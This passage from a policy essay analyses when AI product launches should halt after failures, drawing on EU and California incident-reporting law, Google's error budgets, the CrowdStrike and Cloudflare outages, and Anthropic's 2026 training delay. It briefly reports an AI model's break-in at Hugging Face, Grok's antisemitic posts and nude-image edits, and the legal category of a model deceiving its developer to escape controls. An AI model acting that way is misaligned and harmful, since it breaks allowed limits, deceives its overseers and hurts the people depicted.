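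| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most computationally expensive to train | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days. 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force |

Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* sets out the deadlines in Article 73. National authorities must act within seven days of receiving a report, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. A business that uses an AI system must report an incident itself if it cannot reach the system's maker, for example because the maker has not answered within 24 hours. The 2026 amendment redirects reports about systems the AI Office oversees to that office, which must pass them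 to the relevant national authority.

Article 55 is more useful for a shared fault because it applies to the model's developer wherever the model fails. The EU's voluntary code of practice for such models adds reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. xAI has signed the code's safety chapter. But the incident has to be serious, and an offensive reply that injures nobody may not qualify.

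SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a much higher threshold. It covers four kinds of incident. The first is death or bodily injury resulting from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, and the second is death or bodily injury resulting from loss of control over a model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. Grok's posts about Hitler fit none of these. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could probably count only under the fourth.

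California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, but not when they put an existing model into another product. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not let it stop a launch.

### American courts and government buyers

Congress has not given any federal agency a general power to withdraw an AI model, so officials have to rely on older laws, mostly those against unfair or deceptive business practices.

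A court can use these laws to stop a practice in every product at once. New Mexico wants a permanent ban on xAI's alleged deception, and California wants a court to change how OpenAI develops its models. A state that can't wait for a trial may ask for a preliminary injunction, but judges generally want evidence that the state is likely to win and that waiting would cause serious harm. To delay a car launch, the state would need evidence about the car as well as the social network. These suits also tend to come late. Virginia and Oregon, for example, sued xAI more than ten months after the flood of images began.

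The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, once obtained something close to a full halt. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance in its shops for five years, after the agency alleged that its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. But Rite Aid had already stopped using the system in 2020, so the order prevented a restart without helping the customers the system had already harmed. A newer federal law, the Take It Down Act, requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's request, but it does not apply to the tools that made them.

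Government buyers have more freedom, because they can refuse a product without proving that anyone broke the law. The White House budget office's April 2025 guidance, which Grok's critics cited, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. The guidance does not cover national security systems, so it would not have kept Grok out of Maven. A presidential order of July 2025 calls for contracts that make the supplier pay for removing a language model if the agency ends the contract because the model breaks federal rules on truthfulness and neutrality.

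The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further than present law. It would bar developers from releasing the most powerful AI systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends.

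### One failure, a week before a car launch

Suppose the AI assistant on a large social network starts praising a mass murderer a week before the company plans to launch it in another company's cars in Europe and the United States. The car version can chat, play music and suggest destinations. Nobody yet knows whether the fault is in the model.

| Power | The social network | The car launch |
|---|---|---|
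| Digital Services Act | The Commission can demand information at once and, in an urgent case, seek an interim order | Does not apply |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission could ask the developer to restrict the model | The same request could cover the car if it uses that model |
| SB 53 | No report due | No report due |
| US consumer law | A state can demand documents or sue | A state could seek an injunction, but would need evidence about the car |
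| US vehicle recall law | Does not apply | Applies only if the assistant creates an unreasonable risk of accidents |

In Europe, the Commission would probably start with the network. Some countries make it a crime to glorify terrorism, so some of the posts might be illegal content, and officials could ask whether the platform had assessed the assistant before adding it. An interim order might stop the public replies but would not affect the car. The Commission could act on both products under Article 93, but it would need reason to believe that the model was at fault, which it is unlikely to have within a week.

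In the United States, a state attorney general could write to the company and perhaps ask a judge for an emergency order within three days. The judge would ask why posts on a social network made a car dangerous, and the state could not answer unless someone had tested the version of the assistant used in cars. The state's case would be stronger if the company had falsely told car buyers that it had fixed the fault everywhere.

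The launch would therefore probably go ahead unless the company or the carmaker chose to delay it. But vehicle regulators would have grounds to act if the assistant could distract the driver with false warnings or interfere with the controls. If the assistant had edited photographs to make people appear naked, and the next launch were a phone app in the EU, the new ban would make that launch illegal unless the app had adequate safeguards.

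Officials could still ask that week which version of the model the car will run, whether it shares any instructions or filters with the network, and what happened when engineers replayed the failed conversations to it. The Commission can demand information about a model from its developer, and a state can demand documents in a consumer investigation. The answers might not arrive before Monday, but the carmaker could ask the same questions and, if its contract allowed, refuse to switch the assistant on until it had answers.

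## Standing rules that tie launches to past failures

Current law would rarely stop the car launch in time, so managers with a launch date to meet usually decide whether to halt it. They could agree in advance how much failure they will accept before launches stop. Google's engineers have published such a rule for online services, called an error budget.

### Google's error budget

No online service works all the time. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, on how Google keeps its services reliable, says 100% reliability is the wrong target for almost everything, with exceptions such as pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. Each service instead gets a lower target, and the gap between that target and 100% is its budget for failure. A 99.9% target leaves a budget of 0.1%, so the service may fail for 43.2 of the 43,200 minutes in 30 days.

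A company can also tie releases to the number of failed requests. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out such a rule for an imaginary online game. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 may fail. While failures stay within that limit, developers can release new versions every day. Once the failures of the past four weeks exceed it, all releases stop except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults. Releases resume when the four-week total is back within the limit.

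A 99.9% reliability target allows about 40 minutes of failure in any four weeks. If the game failed for 50 minutes on March 1 and then worked perfectly, releases would stop until March 29, when the outage would drop out of the four-week count.

The freeze protects players because changes cause roughly 70% of outages, by Thurgood's estimate. It also gives developers time for repairs. A single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget requires a postmortem (a written review of what went wrong) and at least one top-priority repair. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* adds that the budget reduces conflict between developers and reliability engineers by giving them a common measure. But Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze a last resort and suggests teams first move some of their time from new features to reliability.

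### A budget for harmful replies

Suppose the assistant's company accepts one harmful reply in every 100,000 conversations. If people hold ten million conversations in four weeks, the budget is 100 harmful replies, and the 101st would stop all expansions. An incident with more than 20 harmful replies would require a postmortem.

Freezing the game's releases protects its players, but halting the car launch doesn't protect people on the social network, who would keep using the faulty assistant until the company patched it or rolled it back. The halt helps only future drivers, and only if the car has the same fault. It would therefore make sense to count each failure only against the products that share its cause. A fault in the trained model would count against the budget of every product that runs the model, while a bad line in the feed's system prompt would count only against the feed's.

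The count also treats all harms alike, so 101 rude jokes in four weeks would stop every launch, while 99 replies that encouraged suicide would stop none. The company could give each kind of harm a weight, such as 1 for an insult, 25 for dangerous advice and 101 for anything likely to get someone killed, so that one reply of the worst kind would exceed the budget. Any weights would be somewhat arbitrary, but the company should choose them before an incident, because afterwards everyone will know which weights would let the launch proceed.

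A server usually records a failed request automatically, but a harmful reply may go unnoticed. Suppose the assistant gives 200 harmful replies in four weeks, twice the limit, and the company detects 40% of them. It counts 80, and launches continue. If it later detects 80%, it counts 160 and launches stop, although the assistant is no worse. The rule would discourage the company from improving its detection. To correct for this, engineers could plant known harmful replies among the real ones and measure what share the detectors catch. If that share is 40%, a count of 80 implies about 200 harmful replies.

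Reading a random sample of conversations would not solve the problem. By the rule of three, confirming a rate of harmful replies below one in 100,000 conversations would take about 300,000 conversations without one, which is too many for people to read.

Elapsed time is a poor guide to when a halt should end. If a fault produced 150 harmful replies in one day, the budget would stop launches for four weeks, even if engineers repaired the fault that afternoon. Launches would also resume after four weeks if the replies had stopped by themselves and nobody had found the cause. OpenAI's restart conditions in 2026 were better in this respect because some of them required evidence of a repair.

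### Staged releases after CrowdStrike

Releasing each change to a few people first can also limit the damage from a fault the company hasn't yet found. Many security companies adopted or tightened this practice after July 19, 2024, when an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The update required CrowdStrike's software to examine 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read the missing one, the computer crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), tests had not revealed the mismatch because they used a wildcard, a setting that accepts any value, for the 21st item, so the software never had to read it. Several earlier updates had worked because they also used the wildcard, so their success was not evidence that an update without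 it would work.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the software itself in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company classed the July 19 update as configuration data, which did not go through those stages. An AI company would have the same gap if it tested each new model on a small group but changed the system prompt for everyone at once. xAI attributed Grok's antisemitic posts to this kind of change to the chatbot's instructions.

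CrowdStrike now sends these updates to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups. It collects data from each group before moving to the next, and rolls the update back if something goes wrong. Customers can decide when and where to install an update. If only 1% of the affected computers had received the July 19 update first, about 85,000 would have crashed.

Urgent fixes also need to be released in stages, even though Google's rule exempts them from a freeze. On December 5, 2025, the internet company Cloudflare changed its systems to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. The change caused failures in about 28% of the web traffic it served for about 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). An outage on November 18 had lasted more than two hours. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) quotes a company statement that, in both cases, a change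 meant to improve security had spread to the entire network.

According to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (2025), Cloudflare then stopped all changes to its network until it had better ways to reverse them. This halt had a restart condition, but it covered changes, not launches. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes the repairs, which the company finished in 2026. Most configuration changes now go out gradually, and software reverses them automatically if it detects trouble. In one important system, non-paying customers receive changes first.

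Stages catch common faults much better than rare ones. If a fault affects one conversation in 100,000, a first ring of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including it, while a ring of a million will almost certainly include it. The company would also learn little about how the assistant treats children in a car from a ring of free users on a social network, so the car launch needs its own rings of families who have agreed to take part.

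### A delay that no incident prompted

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's main training run, called pretraining, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident or concern prompted the decision. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

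Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this delayed some launches. Existing Claude models stayed on sale and smaller-scale research continued, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. This restart condition is weak because outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic has met it.

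One of the measures is a standing rule that whenever Anthropic finishes training a model more advanced than existing ones, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help make later ones more capable, Constantin reports. The rule applies to every such model, so nobody has to detect, count or admit a failure first. But 14 days can pass without anyone learning anything, so the wait is most useful if the company uses the time to run tests and decides beforehand which results would extend it.

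The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that delaying one training run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues during the delay. A 14-day wait after every new model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. These figures depend on speculative assumptions about how AI will speed up research, but a short wait can gain more time than a longer one-time delay because it recurs with every new model.

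### When a delay is worth its cost

Neither a count of past failures nor a fixed waiting period can tell the company whether one particular launch should wait. For that it needs three estimates:

- q, the chance that the new surface has the fault
- h, the harm per week if it does
- b, the benefit per week of launching

It should wait as long as

q × h > b.

The company has to express h and b in the same unit, such as the amount people would pay to avoid the harm or to have the product. It can estimate q from what the two products share and from tests.

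Suppose that after the incident in the feed, the chance q that the car has the fault is 0.2, the weekly harm h if it does is 50, and the weekly benefit b of launching is 5. The expected harm is 0.2 × 50 = 10 a week, twice the benefit, so the company should delay the car launch. Engineers then run a test that would catch the fault four times in five, and the car passes, which lowers q to about 0.05. The expected harm is now about 2.5 a week, half the benefit, so the company should launch. The break-even value of q is b ÷ h, or 10%.

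| Launch (illustrative numbers) | q | h | b | q × h | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, before the test | 0.2 | 50 | 5 | 10 | Wait |
| Car, after it passes | 0.05 | 50 | 5 | 2.5 | Launch |
| Car, after it passes, if the harm would be three times as bad | 0.05 | 150 | 5 | 7.5 | Wait |
| Office assistant that can only summarise documents | 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | Launch |

A 20% chance of the fault is enough to delay the car launch but not the office assistant's, because the office assistant's mistakes do less damage. A single decision for all expansions would be wrong for one of the two.

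Following the formula can also lead a company to launch too early. If q is 0.08, the expected harm is 4 and launching brings a net benefit of 1 a week. If a one-week test would reveal the fault with certainty, the company would lose that benefit for a week, but would then have a 92% chance of launching a sound product worth 5 a week, an average of 4.6. This would make up for the loss within a week of the launch, unless the company would have found and fixed the fault just as quickly in use. The company should therefore run short tests first, even when the expected benefit of launching exceeds the expected harm.

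The company may also leave out harm to other people. If it bears only a fifth of the damage, then in its own accounts h is 10 and the expected harm before the test is 2. It would then launch the car, even though the total expected harm is twice the benefit. An outside reviewer should check h in particular, because h is hard to estimate and the company gains by underestimating it.

### Automatic halts or case-by-case judgement

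An automatic rule stops launches when a set limit is reached or a set event occurs, while under case-by-case judgement managers weigh each incident. Commercial pressure is the main reason to distrust their judgement. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. It concerns the pace of AI research, but a manager with a launch date faces similar pressure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom.

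Investors do not always punish delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. But this was one morning's trading, less than two weeks after the company went public, and the delay took no product off the market, so it is weak evidence that investors would accept a delayed car launch.

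A rule adopted in a calm period protects managers from some of this pressure. Google's *Implementing SLOs* requires everyone with a stake in the service to approve the target first, and the organisation to commit in writing to acting on it. Managers can still face pressure to make exceptions, though. In Thurgood's policy, the chief technology officer settles disputes about the budget, and that officer may want the launch too. An AI company could give the decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on launches, and publish every exception. Cloudflare, which writes that "rules without enforcement are suggestions", uses software to check all its code against its rules and send possible violations to human reviewers. A launch system could similarly block a new product until engineers had filed its test results.

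If reporting a failure automatically stops everyone's launches, staff have a reason to call it something else. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens at AI companies. Case-by-case decisions create the same temptation. Cruise gave regulators an incomplete account of its crash, even though California's officials were using their own judgement about its permits. Google tries to reduce the temptation by holding postmortems that blame nobody. Thurgood's policy says that if staff have wrongly left out errors that would have broken the budget, the team must work on reliability. An AI company could go further and make the halt longer if someone concealed the incident. According to a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei wants a law requiring companies to disclose serious incidents publicly.

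Publicity is a poor measure of severity. Google kept Gemini from drawing people for six months after some embarrassing pictures. Grok's app made more graphic images than Grok did on X, but faced restrictions later. A rule based on press coverage would repeat this bias. It would stop launches after a public joke but not after a dangerous reply in a private chat. Publicity still has some value, because a company cannot hide what everyone has seen, and outsiders sometimes find a fault first, as they did with the Kumma bear. A sensible rule would require an investigation within a day of press coverage and use a written severity scale to decide whether launches stop.

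One objection to halting a launch is that rivals may not wait. Constantin reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that OpenAI has also acknowledged the competitive disadvantage. This objection is stronger for a new generation of models than for launching an assistant in one more product. A carmaker that has spent months integrating one company's assistant is unlikely to replace it because of a week of tests, though it might if halts became frequent.

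Buyers can also apply one rule to all competitors. After the CrowdStrike failure, Microsoft required its security partners to release Windows updates gradually and monitor the results, as Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) explains. Companies that do not meet the requirements lose their access as partners, a Microsoft executive said in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*. A carmaker or government agency could demand the same tests of every assistant it buys, so a careful supplier would not lose the contract to a careless one.

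Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that good practices also spread without being required, because rivals copy whatever helps a company recruit. He offers his own experience as evidence, not figures, and he runs a company that benefits from a reputation for good practices. He also wants Congress to require all frontier companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.

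Judgement clearly works better than a rule once engineers know the cause of a failure. If the fault is in code that only the feed uses, a rule that still held back the office assistant would delay it needlessly. But engineers rarely know the cause on the first day, and managers who want to launch can always hope it is harmless. It is therefore better for a rule to start the halt and for people to decide when to end it. A serious failure would automatically stop, for a week, every launch that shared a layer that might have caused it. Engineers would test those products during that week, and a launch could go ahead as soon as its expected harm fell below its benefit.

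With the numbers for the car before its test, the automatic week-long delay would turn out to be unnecessary four times in five, and each time it would lose a benefit of 5. In the fifth case it would lose the same benefit but prevent harm of 50, for a net benefit of 45.
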